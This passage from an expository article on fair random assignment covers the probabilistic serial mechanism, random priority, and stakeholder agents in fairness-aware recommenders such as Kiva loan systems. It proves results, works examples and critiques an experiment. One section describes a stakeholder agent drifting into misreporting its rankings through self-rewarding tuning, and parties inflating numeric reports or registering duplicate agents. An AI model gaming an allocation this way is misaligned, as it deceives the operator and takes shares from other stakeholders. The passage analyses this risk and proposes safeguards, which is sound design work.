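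With more users, much of the randomness can disappear. Suppose two lenders of each type, u1, u2 and u3, arrive together. H and A eat the u1 lenders until time 1, while L eats one unit of the u2 lenders. H and L then finish the u2 lenders at time 3/2 while A eats u3 lenders, and all three finish the u3 lenders at time 2. In Aziz's draw, H and A each get a u1 lender, L gets a u2 lender and A also gets a u3 lender, all with certainty. One coin toss decides whether H or L gets the remaining u2 lender, and the other gets the remaining u3 lender.

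However, the operator has to use a suitable draw. Aziz points out that if two agents rank two objects identically, tossing one coin to decide who gets both objects matches the probabilistic serial shares but is not envy-free up to one object.

The standard is also fairly weak, because the object it ignores can be the most valuable one. If user 1 is worth 1 to every agent and the other five are worth 0.01 each, an allocation that gives one agent 1.01 and the others 0.02 each still passes. Small batches weaken it further. If the operator runs the mechanism afresh for every three users, each batch passes automatically, but H could lose the toss for u1 ten times in a row. A single run with all thirty users would give H and A exactly five u1 lenders each, but all the users would have to be there at the start.

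### Adding efficiency

Aziz's draw is ordinally efficient before and after the lottery, but stronger kinds of efficiency can conflict with fairness. Freeman, Shah and Vaish prove this with an example of two agents, H and A, and two users. H values the users at 1 and 2, and A values them at 1 and 3. Any allocation that is envy-free up to one object must give each agent one user.

If H gets the better user, H has 2 and A has 1. This is inefficient compared with a table of shares, because giving H the other user and half of the better one, and A the other half, would keep H at 2 and raise A to 1.5. The only remaining option is to always give A the better user. H then gets 1, less than half of the 3 it assigns to both users together.

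Therefore, no lottery can always give each agent at least the value of an equal split before the draw and also be envy-free up to one object and efficient in this sense after it. Pseudo-markets produce tables that are envy-free and efficient in expected utility, so when agents can hold several objects, an operator can't always draw from such a table and meet both of the after-draw conditions. Freeman, Shah and Vaish show that a weaker standard can be met, in which envy disappears if the envious agent gains one object and the envied agent loses one.

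Aziz proves a similar result for efficiency judged only against other whole results, not against tables of shares. Suppose there is one object a and three identical objects b. Agent 1 values a at 3, agent 2 values it at 1.5, and both value each b at 1. Both prefer a to b, so freedom from envy under all utilities that fit the rankings requires each agent to get a with probability 1/2. When agent 2 gets a, agent 1 must get at least two of the b objects to be envy-free up to one object. But both agents would then gain if agent 2 traded a for two of agent 1's b objects.

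This proof requires the lottery to be envy-free for every set of utilities that fits the rankings. If it only has to be envy-free for the agents' actual utilities, nobody knows whether there is always a lottery whose outcomes are all efficient and envy-free up to one object. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness for Mixed Goods and Chores* (Aziz, Bu and colleagues, 2026) still lists the question as open. The conflict disappears if each agent values some objects equally and the rest at zero. In that case, Aziz's method, combined with Katta and Sethuraman's treatment of ties, is fair and efficient both before and after the draw.

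### Stricter tests and harder problems

Envy-freeness up to any object is a stricter test, because the envy must disappear whichever object is removed from the other agent's set. Kavitha, Panchapakesan and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees with Fairer Endings*, study it for lexicographic preferences, where an agent prefers any set containing its favourite object to any set without it, and so on down its ranking. Even with these preferences, some rankings allow no lottery that is envy-free by stochastic dominance before the draw and envy-free up to any object after it.

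Their algorithm guarantees each agent at least 90% of the expected value it would get from any other agent's lottery, and every result is efficient and envy-free up to any object. But the preferences they assume seem a poor fit for stakeholder agents. Under those preferences, if three agents rank six users in the same order, envy-freeness up to any object would require one agent to get only user 1, another only user 2, and the third the other four. An agent with compatibility scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 would much rather have the last four users than user 1 alone.

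Babaioff and Grofman (2026), in *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness via Sum-of-Variances Minimization*, try to avoid extreme results by choosing the lottery that minimises the sum of the agents' variances, subject to each agent expecting at least its equal share of the total value. Every result is envy-free up to any object when all agents have the same values, but the method can fail when their values differ, even with two agents and two objects.

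Suppose H values two users at 0.95 and 0.05, and A values them at 0.6 and 0.4. If each agent must get one user, only a fair coin toss gives both an expected value of at least 0.5, and their variances add up to about 0.21. Another lottery gives H the first user and A the second with probability 5/6, and gives A both with probability 1/6. Both agents still expect at least 0.5, and the variances add up to about 0.18. The method therefore gives H some chance of getting nothing, although the perfectly balanced coin toss also meets the 0.5 minimum.

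Aziz and colleagues extend the original guarantee to objects that some agents want and others want to avoid, such as the job of cooking in a shared home. With separate lotteries for desirable objects and chores, removing envy might take two changes, one for each lottery. They therefore link the two draws, so that an agent usually gets a desirable object only if it also gets a chore in the first round. The lottery stays envy-free before the draw, and every result is envy-free up to one object. This method requires numerical utilities. If the agents give only rankings, and the guarantees must hold for all utilities that fit them, ending the envy can require removing two objects.

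Unequal claims also weaken the guarantee, so an operator that gives some agents larger shares may have to accept more envy after the draw than one that treats all agents equally. Aziz and colleagues report earlier work showing that weighted envy-freeness before the draw can be incompatible with even a weak form of weighted envy-freeness up to one object after it. Weighted envy-freeness before the draw is always compatible with a looser version, in which one object counts as moved from the envied agent to the envious one.

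## What an agent can gain by misreporting

The guarantees of the probabilistic serial mechanism apply to the rankings that agents submit. If an agent gains by submitting a false ranking, the shares may be efficient for that ranking but wasteful for the true one.

A rule is strategy-proof if, whatever the other agents report, an agent's true ranking gives it a lottery over objects that stochastically dominates every lottery it could get by misreporting. A rule is weakly strategy-proof if no misreport gives an agent a different lottery that stochastically dominates the one it gets by reporting truthfully. The probabilistic serial mechanism is not strategy-proof, and it is weakly strategy-proof only when there are at least as many agents as objects.

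### A false report that pays

L's true ranking is u2, u1, u3. Suppose H and A report honestly but L reports u1, u2, u3. All three agents then eat u1, which runs out at time 1/3. H and L eat u2 next and finish it at time 5/6. A eats half of u3 in that time, and the three agents share the rest.

| L's report | L's shares of u1, u2, u3 | Chance of u2 | Chance of u2 or u1 | Expected utility if u2, u1, u3 are worth 1, 0.9, 0 | Expected utility if they are worth 1, 0.5, 0 |
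|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u2, u1, u3 (true) | 0, 3/4, 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| u1, u2, u3 (false) | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Neither row dominates the other, because the honest report gives L a better chance of its favourite and the false one gives it a better chance of avoiding u3. If u3 is worth nothing to L, the false report benefits L whenever it values u1 more than three quarters as much as u2. This works because H and A start on u1 and nobody else takes any of u2 until u1 is gone, so L can take some of u1 first and then move to u2.

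A loses, as its chance of u1 falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The result is also inefficient, since L and H would both gain if L gave H its 1/3 chance of u1 in return for a 1/3 chance of u2. H and A still envy nobody, because the proof of envy-freeness requires only that the agent comparing the rows eats according to its true ranking. For the same reason, an honest agent always does at least as well as under an equal split, whatever the others report.

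### Agents that can hold several users

The weak guarantee fails when agents can receive more than one object. Suppose four users arrive for two agents, H and L. H ranks the users 1, 2, 3, 4, and L ranks them 2, 3, 1, 4. If both report honestly, H gets all of user 1 and half each of users 3 and 4. If H reports 2, 1, 3, 4 instead, it shares user 2 with L and then eats user 1 alone while L eats user 3. H ends with all of user 1 and half each of users 2 and 4.

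H has exchanged half of user 3 for half of user 2, whom it prefers, so it gains whatever its exact utilities are, as long as they are additive. If it values users 1 and 2 at almost 1 and the others at almost 0, its total utility rises from about 1 to about 1.5.

In experiments with the probabilistic serial mechanism, Aziz and colleagues found that agents could gain by misreporting more often as the number of objects per agent grew. At least one agent could gain in up to about 99% of ranking profiles. This applies to stakeholder agents, since a few of them usually share many users.

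### Why no rule has every property

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that with four or more agents, no strategy-proof rule can be ordinally efficient and also treat equals equally. With three or fewer, random priority has all three properties.

The conflict arises because strategy-proofness requires that an agent get the same total share of its k best objects even if it reports those k in a different order. This follows by the same reasoning as the weaker form of invariance. The probabilistic serial mechanism violates this condition in the running example, where L's total share of u1 and u2 is 3/4 with one order and 5/6 with the other.

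Suppose that a rule for four agents and four objects has all three properties. If all four agents report the ranking abcd, meaning a first and d last, equal treatment gives each of them a quarter of each object. If one agent switches to bacd, its shares of c and d can't change, so it still has 1/2 of a and b together. It can't hold any a, because the other agents hold some b and both sides would gain by trading a for b. The other three therefore get 1/3 of a each.

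Changing one agent's ranking at a time in this way determines the share of a that an abcd agent must get alongside various other rankings, as shown in the second column of the table. If that agent then switches to adbc, its favourite is still a, so its share of a stays the same. Everyone else ranks d last, so the rest of its row must be d. Otherwise it could trade its b or c for another agent's d.

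| Rankings of the other three agents | Share of a for the fourth agent | Its share of d when it reports adbc | Share of d for an acbd agent | Share of d for each bacd agent | Share of d for each abcd agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abcd, abcd, abcd | 1/4 | 3/4 | | | 1/12 |
| abcd, abcd, acbd | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/12 | | 1/12 |
| abcd, abcd, bacd | 1/3 | 2/3 | | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| abcd, bacd, bacd | 1/2 | 1/2 | | 1/8 | 1/4 |
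| abcd, acbd, bacd | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| acbd, bacd, bacd | 5/12 | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/8 | |

An agent that switches between abcd, acbd and bacd keeps the same share of d, because d is last in all three. In the last line, the acbd agent must therefore get 1/4 of d, as it would by reporting abcd (fourth line), and each bacd agent must get 1/8 (fifth line). The four shares of d then add up to 13/12, which is impossible. For more than four agents, the proof adds one object for each extra agent, which that agent ranks first and everyone else ranks last. Efficiency then requires that each extra agent get its own object, and the same argument applies to the other four agents.

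The argument uses strategy-proofness only to show that these totals must match. *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Assignment Rules* (Donthu, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chun and Yun proved the impossibility in 2020 from the weaker condition that the totals match.

Envy-freeness is even harder to combine with strategy-proofness. Nesterov's *Fairness and Efficiency in a Random Assignment* (2014) proves that with three or more agents, no strategy-proof rule is both envy-free and efficient after the draw. For three agents, this follows from Bogomolnaia and Moulin's proof that random priority is the only strategy-proof rule that is efficient after the draw and treats equals equally. An envy-free rule always treats equals equally, so it would have to be random priority, but in the running example H can envy L under random priority.

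The next table combines these theorems with Nesterov's two results on weaker fairness standards. It shows what a strategy-proof rule can achieve with four or more agents.

| Fairness standard | With efficiency after the draw | With ordinal efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of equals | Possible (random priority) | Impossible |
| At least as good as an equal split | Possible (random priority) | Impossible |
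| Weak envy-freeness | Possible (random priority) | Impossible |
| Envy-freeness | Impossible | Impossible |

Having agents report numerical utilities instead of rankings doesn't solve this problem. Zhou proved in 1990 that no strategy-proof rule is both symmetric between agents and efficient in expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser's pseudo-market has both properties, so agents can sometimes gain by misreporting in it.

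### How much an agent can gain

An envy-free and efficient rule can't prevent all manipulation, so the size of the gain matters. Wang, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Bounded Incentives in Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule*, prove that when there are at least as many agents as objects, no false report can give an agent more than 1.5 times the expected utility it would get by reporting honestly.

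An agent can gain the most, relative to its honest utility, when it values some objects at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0. Its honest utility is then the time T at which the last of its valued objects runs out. No false report can make those objects last longer than they would if the agent weren't eating. If at least two other agents are eating each object when it runs out, they can eat the absent agent's share in half the time it took, so the objects last until 1.5 × T at most. If T is at least 2/3, the bound holds because no agent's utility can exceed 1. The remaining case, where an agent shares an object with only one other, takes up most of the proof.

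The bound is tight. Suppose 100 agents share 100 objects. Agents 1 and 2 rank them in order from 1 to 100, and the other 98 agents do the same except that they put object 1 last. Agent 1 values only objects 1 to 49. If it reports truthfully, it splits object 1 with agent 2, and by time 1/2 the others have eaten everything else it values, so its utility is 1/2. If it instead eats objects 2 to 49 with the other 98 agents and then moves to object 1, its utility is about 0.74, which approaches 3/4 as the numbers of agents and objects grow.

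Typical gains are much smaller. Wang and colleagues generated 10,000 random sets of rankings for each market size from 8 to 20 agents, with as many objects as agents. They gave one agent between two and six valued objects and tried every order in which it could report them. On average, the best report raised the agent's utility by 2% to 6%, even though it knew all the other rankings.

An agent may not be able to find its best report. Aziz and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. This is only weak protection, because the result concerns the worst case and a program needs only a profitable false report, not the best one. With eight objects there are 40,320 possible rankings, and a computer can easily try them all. People seem to be worse at finding the best report, since participants in an experiment that Wang and colleagues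 cite did not manipulate the mechanism optimally.

Kojima and Manea (2010), in *Incentives in the probabilistic serial mechanism*, prove that, for an agent with given utilities and a fixed number of kinds of object, honesty is the best report once there are enough copies of each kind, whatever the other agents do and however many of them there are. Suppose there are q lenders of each type u1, u2 and u3, and q agents with each of the rankings of H, A and L, and that each agent receives one lender. A single L agent that reports u1 first gains only if u1 is worth more than 1 − 1/(4q) times as much to it as u2. If u1 is worth 0.9 times as much as u2, the agent gains 0.05 when q = 1 and 0.01 when q = 2, and it loses when q is 3 or more.

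This reassurance depends on having many agents, each doing a small share of the eating. If H, A and L alone divide 100 lenders of each type, L still does a third of the eating. Its false report raises its total from 75 to 80, the same proportional gain as with one lender of each type.

### When every agent reports strategically

An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. *Equilibria Under the Probabilistic Serial Rule* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2015) proves that one always exists. The proof divides the eating into tiny turns, which the agents take one after another, knowing all the earlier moves. Working backwards from the last turn gives a best move at every point. The order in which an agent eats when everyone follows these moves is the ranking it reports in the equilibrium.

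If L values the users at 1, 0.9 and 0, its false report and the honest reports from H and A form an equilibrium, because neither H nor A can do better by changing its own report. The waste therefore remains, even though H and L would both like to trade.

Agents may not reach an equilibrium by adjusting their reports. In an example with two agents and five objects, their best replies cycle. Finding an equilibrium is NP-hard in general, but with two agents a fast method finds one that gives the same shares as honest reports.

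Aziz and colleagues also checked every possible set of reports in small simulated problems with up to four agents. In the vast majority of equilibria, the agents' total utility was the same as under honest reporting. The largest increase was below 23% and the largest decrease below 18%. These totals don't show losses for individual agents, such as A's loss in the running example.

### Random priority as the truthful alternative

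Under random priority, L has no reason to misreport. Its row is (0, 5/6, 1/6) if it reports honestly. Reporting u1 first would change this to (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), which is worse for any utilities that fit its ranking. An agent's report doesn't affect its place in the order or what earlier agents take. It determines only which of the remaining objects the agent gets, so reporting the true ranking is always best.

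*An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (Basteck, 2025) shows that random priority is the only rule that is efficient after the draw, treats equals equally and satisfies probabilistic monotonicity. Probabilistic monotonicity means that if rankings change so that every agent ranks its object in some complete assignment at least as high as before, the probability of that assignment does not fall. For example, random priority gives u1 to H, u3 to A and u2 to L with probability 1/2. If A moves u3 to the top of its ranking, the probability rises to 1.

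Probabilistic monotonicity implies strategy-proofness, but strategy-proofness alone doesn't always single out random priority. In *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026) show that, for two or more agents and objects, it does so with up to three agents and any number of objects, or with four agents and four objects. For every other size, they construct alternatives by slightly adjusting the probabilities. These alternatives offer an operator no obvious advantage.

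Under random priority, no agent can gain by misreporting alone, but a group can gain by misreporting together. Basteck cites a proof by Bade that every rule that is symmetric and efficient after the draw has this weakness. In the four-agent example of waste under random priority, two agents rank the objects a, b, c, d and two rank them b, a, c, d. If all four agree to move the other pair's favourite down to third place, each gets its probabilistic serial shares, which all four prefer to the shares they get by reporting truthfully.

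### Agents on the same team

Aird and colleagues assume that stakeholder agents won't manipulate. They reason that designers can ignore strategic reports and collusion because one organisation develops all the agents with good intentions, so the agents are "on the same team".

Misreporting is impossible if the operator writes every agent's scoring formula, computes compatibility from the users' own histories and fixes the formulas without regard to how each agent fares in the lottery. Nobody chooses a report under these conditions, so the operator can use the probabilistic serial mechanism for its efficiency and envy-freeness, and its lack of strategy-proofness does not matter.

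However, an agent may come to misreport even if no one intends it to. Aird and colleagues suggest that a learning mechanism could tune an agent's internal parameters based on its results. If those parameters affect L's ranking and the tuning rewards L's own results, it may lead L to report u1 first, because that yields 0.80 instead of 0.75. To avoid this, the operator can exclude the ranking formula from such tuning or tune all the agents toward a common goal. The team in charge of an agent could also produce the same effect by hand if it adjusted the agent's scores whenever the agent seemed to be losing out.

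The assumption fails if separate parties, such as the local organisations that distribute the loans, run the agents. Aird and colleagues acknowledge that their architecture couldn't detect an agent designed to cause harm. The simplest defence is for the operator to compute the rankings itself and let each party choose only which loans its agent promotes. A party could still choose those loans strategically, but it couldn't directly rewrite its list of preferred users.

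If the parties must submit their own rankings, the choice of rule depends on how many there are. With many agents that each receive few users, an agent can gain little from a false report under the probabilistic serial mechanism. With three or four agents and thousands of users, random priority seems safer, provided each agent picks one user at a time from a small batch and the batches are independent. But under random priority H may envy L, and with four or more agents some probability is wasted. Keeping the other agents' rankings secret helps for a while, but a party that sees the results of hundreds of batches can infer them.

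Numerical reports are easier to exploit than rankings. In the worked example by Aird and colleagues, a lottery favours agents according to their own measures of how unfairly the system has treated them and how compatible the user is. A self-interested party could always report the worst possible treatment and a perfect match. Raising all its compatibility scores without changing their order would gain it nothing under the probabilistic serial mechanism, which uses only the order. But neither that mechanism nor random priority stops a party from registering a second agent to get a second equal claim, so the operator has to give equal claims to parties rather than to agents.

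## Probabilistic serial in a recommender system

An operator using the probabilistic serial mechanism in a recommender system must first choose whether stakeholder agents eat users, as H, A and L have done so far, or users eat agents. The mechanism rules out envy only among the eaters, so this choice determines whether the guarantee covers agents or users. Users are the eaters in the system that Sonboli and colleagues built in 2020.

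### Two readings of the same scores

The compatibility scores in the next table are invented, but they fit the rankings of H, A and L. Each column ranks the users for one agent, and each row ranks the agents for one user.

| User | H | A | L | The user's ranking of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | H, A, L |
| u2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | L, H, A |
| u3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | A, H, L |

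If the users do the eating, each starts on a different agent and eats all of it, so H gets u1, L gets u2 and A gets u3 with certainty. No user envies another, but A envies H because A ranks u1 first.

If the agents eat, H and A each get half of u1, and no agent envies another. But user u3 now has reason to envy u1. The chances of H, A and L are 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for u1, and 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 for u3. Since u3 ranks L last, it would prefer u1's chances whatever its exact utilities are.

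The same limit applies when both sides are people. *On Fairness and Stability in Two-Sided Matchings* (2021) uses the mechanism as one step in a matching algorithm, and the envy-freeness guarantee it takes from Bogomolnaia and Moulin covers only the eating side.

The equal split is always envy-free on both sides. This example allows a better table that is also envy-free on both sides, with the rows H (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), A (2/5, 0, 3/5) and L (1/5, 3/5, 1/5). But that table is wasteful, because H and L would both gain if L gave H its share of u1 in return for some of H's share of u2. The same trade would also benefit u1 and u2.

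No efficient table is envy-free on both sides here. Envy-freeness requires u1 and u3 to have equal chances of L, since both rank L last, and H and L to have equal shares of u3, since both rank u3 last. If L had none of u1, it would also have none of u3, and neither would H. A would then have to take all of u3, leaving u1 to H alone, and A would envy H. So L must have some of u1, which it could always trade for some of u2, and this makes the table inefficient.

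Letting the users eat also requires the stronger assumption that scores from H, A and L are comparable, because ranking the agents for a user means comparing those scores.

### Why the mechanism needs a batch

When only one user arrives, the mechanism is an equal lottery. If three agents eat that user, each gets a share of 1/3, whatever their scores.

If the single user eats instead, the result depends on the agents' capacities, meaning how much of each agent there is to eat. If each agent has a capacity of 1, the user gets its favourite for certain. If the capacities add up to 1, the user eats everything, so its shares equal the capacities however it ranks the agents.

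Rankings and competition matter only when several users arrive together, so the operator has to collect a batch of users before running the mechanism. This is easy for recommendations sent by email, but a lender who has just opened the search page won't wait for a batch to fill.

If the agents eat, each usually receives several users from a batch. They can eat one user at a time or several at once. *Random assignment with multi-unit demands* (2014) studies the second version, in which an agent due to receive c users eats its c best remaining users at the same time, each at speed 1. This version is envy-free and, unlike eating one user at a time, also weakly strategy-proof, but its result can be inefficient even after the draw.

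Suppose again that H ranks four users 1, 2, 3, 4 and L ranks them 2, 3, 1, 4. Eating one user at a time gives H all of user 1 and L all of user 2. If they eat two at a time, both start on user 2 and each get half, and H gets only 3/4 of user 1 while L gets the rest. Both would gain if L traded its quarter of user 1 for a quarter of user 2 from H.

### The 2020 system

In the system of Sonboli and colleagues, each stakeholder agent is a function that reorders loans based on one sensitive feature, such as the borrower's country or gender. It adds a bonus to the score of every loan with a protected value of that feature. The functions have no preferences over users. The operator processes each batch of users in four steps.

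1. Each user ranks the functions by tolerance for variety. The tolerance for a feature is the entropy of the user's history, −Σ P(f) ln P(f), where P(f) is the fraction of the user's past loans with the value f. The tolerance for variety in sector is 0 for a lender with loans in one sector and ln 4, or about 1.39, for a lender with loans split evenly over four. The system breaks ties at random.
2. Each function gets a capacity in proportion to its need. The needs, scaled to add up to 1, are multiplied by a factor that Sonboli and colleagues don't define. It is presumably the number of users in the batch, because the capacities then provide exactly one function per user.
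3. The users eat the functions at equal speed.
4. The system draws one function for each user, using the user's shares as probabilities.

Each need is calculated from a fairness score, 1 − |1 − 2e|, where e is the average fraction of protected items in recent lists. If protected items fill a tenth of the places, the score is 0.2 and the need is 0.8. The score reaches 1 only when they fill half. A small constant added to every need keeps the lottery defined when all the scores are 1.

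The maximum of the entropy formula depends on how many values a feature has, a weakness that Sonboli and colleagues don't discuss. A lender who divides loans evenly between men and women gets the highest possible tolerance for gender, ln 2 or about 0.69, while dividing them evenly among three countries gives 1.10 for country. Most lenders would therefore tend to rank country above gender. Dividing each entropy by its maximum would correct this.

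The weakness matters because the mechanism relies on differences between users. If all users rank the functions in the same order, they eat each function together, and every user's shares equal the scaled needs, as in a lottery based on need alone.

### Four users and three functions

Suppose four users arrive, and the functions f1, f2 and f3 have fairness scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. If we ignore the small constant, the functions' needs are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their capacities are 2, 1.2 and 0.8.

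| User | Ranking | Eats from 0 to 0.6 | Eats from 0.6 to 0.8 | Eats from 0.8 to 1 | Shares of f1, f2, f3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, each | f2, f1, f3 | f2 | f1 | f1 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| 3 | f3, f1, f2 | f3 | f3 | f1 | 0.2, 0, 0.8 |
| 4 | f1, f2, f3 | f1 | f1 | f1 | 1, 0, 0 |

A lottery based on need alone would give every user the shares (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Probabilistic serial gives f1, f2 and f3 the same expected numbers of users as this lottery, but it raises users' average chance of getting their favourite function from 32.5% to 75% and never gives a user their least favourite.

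In any such batch, every user does at least as well as under the need lottery, whatever the rankings. This is because the need lottery splits the capacities equally, and an envy-free table is at least as good for everyone as an equal split.

The functions are guaranteed only their expected numbers of users. The capacity of f1 determines how many users it gets on average, and the users' rankings determine which ones, even if other users would be better opportunities for f1.

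Separate draws can also fail to match the capacities. In the example, f1 always gets user 4 and, on average, one of the other three users.

| Users who get f1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 28.8% | 45.6% | 22.4% | 3.2% |

Similarly, f2 gets nobody 16% of the time, although its capacity is 1.2. A single joint draw avoids this. The operator assigns user 4 to f1, then picks one of users 1, 2 and 3 to join them, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The other two get their favourites. Every user's chances stay the same, but f1 always gets exactly two users and f2 always gets one or two.

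Even with separate draws, the number of users who get each function varies less than under the need lottery. If user i gets a function with probability p(i), the variance of the number of users who get it is the sum of p(i) × (1 − p(i)). For a given expected number of users, this sum is largest when all the probabilities are equal, as they are under the need lottery.

| Method | Variance for f1 | Variance for f2 | Variance for f3 |
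|---|---|---|---|
| Need lottery | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Eating, separate draws | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Eating, joint draw | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

### The experiment on films and loans

Sonboli and colleagues compared their system with three other rules. The equal lottery gives every function the same chance, the need lottery gives each one a chance proportional to its need, and the worst-off-first rule always picks the function with the greatest need.

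The film data consisted of 361,468 ratings of 6,037 films by 6,000 users. The Kiva data was harder to use because each loan needs only a limited number of lenders, so few lenders have funded the same loans. Sonboli and colleagues therefore grouped similar loans into clusters and treated each cluster as one item. They then dropped the clusters and lenders with little activity, which left 2,673 clusters, 4,005 lenders and 110,371 lending actions.

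They had no list of protected groups from Kiva, so they did a trial run and protected the values that the recommender rarely suggested. On Kiva these included Indonesia, Nigeria, Yemen and male borrowers.

A standard recommender learned from 80% of each user's history and produced lists of ten items. Sonboli and colleagues put the users in random order to simulate arrivals and divided them into batches of 0.5% of users, about 30 film users or 20 lenders. They computed needs once per batch from the previous 20 batches.

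Accuracy is measured by nDCG, a score that is higher when the items a user chose appear near the top of the list. Fairness is the exposure of protected items, averaged over all the sensitive features, and its variance shows how much fairness changed over time.

| Data | Rule | Accuracy | Accuracy lost | Fairness | Variance of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | No reordering | 0.143 | | 0.039 | 0.000005 |
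| Films | Equal lottery | 0.107 | 25% | 0.179 | 0.0038 |
| Films | Worst-off first | 0.106 | 26% | 0.178 | 0.0013 |
| Films | Need lottery | 0.104 | 27% | 0.170 | 0.0015 |
| Films | Probabilistic serial | 0.109 | 24% | 0.171 | 0.00023 |
| Kiva | No reordering | 0.057 | | 0.214 | 0.0002 |
| Kiva | Equal lottery | 0.045 | 21% | 0.323 | 0.0011 |
| Kiva | Worst-off first | 0.043 | 25% | 0.322 | 0.0009 |
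| Kiva | Need lottery | 0.045 | 21% | 0.325 | 0.0010 |
| Kiva | Probabilistic serial | 0.048 | 16% | 0.327 | 0.0001 |

The losses in the table are calculated from the published accuracy scores. Sonboli and colleagues write that their system lost 5.5% of accuracy on the Kiva data, but their scores of 0.057 and 0.048 imply a loss of about 16%. Rounding can't explain the gap, because the unrounded scores would still give a loss between 14% and 17%. The system still lost less accuracy than the other three rules on both datasets. Sonboli and colleagues say they did not try to keep the losses small, because with weaker reordering they would have needed a longer experiment to tell the rules apart.

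Average fairness hardly differed between the four rules. On the film data, the equal lottery did best, although it doesn't use past results. The differences on Kiva were no larger than 0.005, and the paper gives no margins of error.

The clear difference is in the variance. On the film data, the variance under the probabilistic serial mechanism was less than a fifth of that under any other rule, and on Kiva it was about a ninth of the next lowest. At least part of this probably comes from the effect in the four-user example, where unequal shares make the number of users per function more predictable. A separate problem with the worst-off-first rule is that it gives the whole batch to one function, because the needs stay fixed within a batch.

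The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the eating procedure. The other three rules ignore the users' tolerances, so the small gain in accuracy could come simply from using them. A fairer test would include another rule that uses them, such as random priority with the same capacities. Sonboli and colleagues also didn't measure envy or ordinal efficiency, the two properties that distinguish the mechanism in theory. Because they averaged fairness over the features, their results don't show whether the most neglected group gained.

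### Later tests

Later work by the same research group has not repeated the comparison. *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* (2023) tests a worst-off-first rule, a lottery based on need and compatibility, and a rule that gives every agent some weight. Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024) use the same three mechanisms with agents that define fairness in different ways. Aird and colleagues mention the probabilistic serial mechanism only as one possible way to choose agents.

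One likely reason is that their newer system handles users one at a time as they arrive, and in that setting the mechanism has no advantage over a simple lottery. Forster and colleagues write that researchers still lack a broad, systematic evaluation of voting rules across domains and groups of stakeholders. The 2020 experiment, a single simulation on two datasets, therefore remains the main evidence on how the mechanism performs in a recommender system.

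### Envy between people

*Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2026) applies envy-freeness to people who compete for places on recommendation lists. The setting is services such as online dating, where each person receives a list of people on the other side and also appears on those people's lists. A person's exposure is their chance of appearing at each position on each of those lists. One person envies another on the same side if they would expect more matches with the other's exposure than with their own.

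Suppose Ann and Bea both want to meet Carl, who would certainly accept Ann and would accept Bea with probability 0.8. Carl looks at the second person on his list half as often as at the first.

| Order of Carl's list | Ann's expected matches | Bea's expected matches | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann always first | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.40 |
| Fair coin toss for first place | 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.35 | 0.45 |

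Always putting Ann first gives the most matches, but Bea envies her, because she could expect 0.8 matches in Ann's place. A coin toss removes the envy but lowers the expected total by 0.05 matches. Tomita and Yokoyama reach such compromises by maximising Nash social welfare, the product of the expected matches of everyone on one side. The coin toss gives the highest product here. Each person's lists also affect the other side's chances, so Tomita and Yokoyama's method improves the two sides' lists in turn.

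They prove that if the lists maximise the product for both sides and only the first place on each list counts, nobody on either side envies anyone. If lower places count too, some envy can remain, but it is small provided that each person has enough others with similar prospects. The alternating search converged in their experiments, but it may not find the best lists.

One of their tests on real data used estimated preferences for 200 men and 200 women from a Japanese dating service. The next table shows the results when attention declines slowly down the list. Each case of one person envying another counts as an envious pair, out of 79,600 possible pairs.

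| Method | Expected matches | Envious pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by the chance of mutual interest | 106.0 | 1,373 |
| Maximise total matches | 111.4 | 765 |
| Repeated one-to-one matching | 96.8 | 246 |
| Maximise Nash social welfare | 90.4 | 45 |

Maximizing the product instead of the number of matches reduces envious pairs by 94% and matches by 19%. These results come from simulations, and Tomita and Yokoyama leave tests on a live service to future work.

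This approach differs from Sonboli and colleagues' 2020 system in what people could envy. That system protects lenders from envying each other's chances of a reordering function, which they never see. People in a dating service care directly about how often they appear, and the strength of their interest counts as well as the order of their preferences. The method therefore needs numerical estimates, not just the rankings that the eating algorithm uses.

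On Kiva, the closest counterpart to a dating user is a borrower whose loan competes for a place on the lists. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a measure that would suit this case, called mean max envy. It is the average, over all items, of the most each item could gain by taking over another item's exposure. In the example with Carl, if Ann always comes first, Bea could gain 0.4 and Ann nothing, so the measure is 0.2. If a coin toss decides who comes first, it is 0. An operator could use the measure to check whether a clinic's loan would have done better in the places given to another loan, whichever rule selected the stakeholder agents.

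## Selecting agents by need and compatibility

The group that built the 2020 system later designed a successor, SCRUF-D (Social Choice for Recommendation Under Fairness – Dynamic), which makes each recommendation list when its user arrives. *Multi-agent Social Choice for Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation* (Burke, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it, and Aird and colleagues ran its main experiments, which test simpler rules than the probabilistic serial mechanism.

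### Two phases

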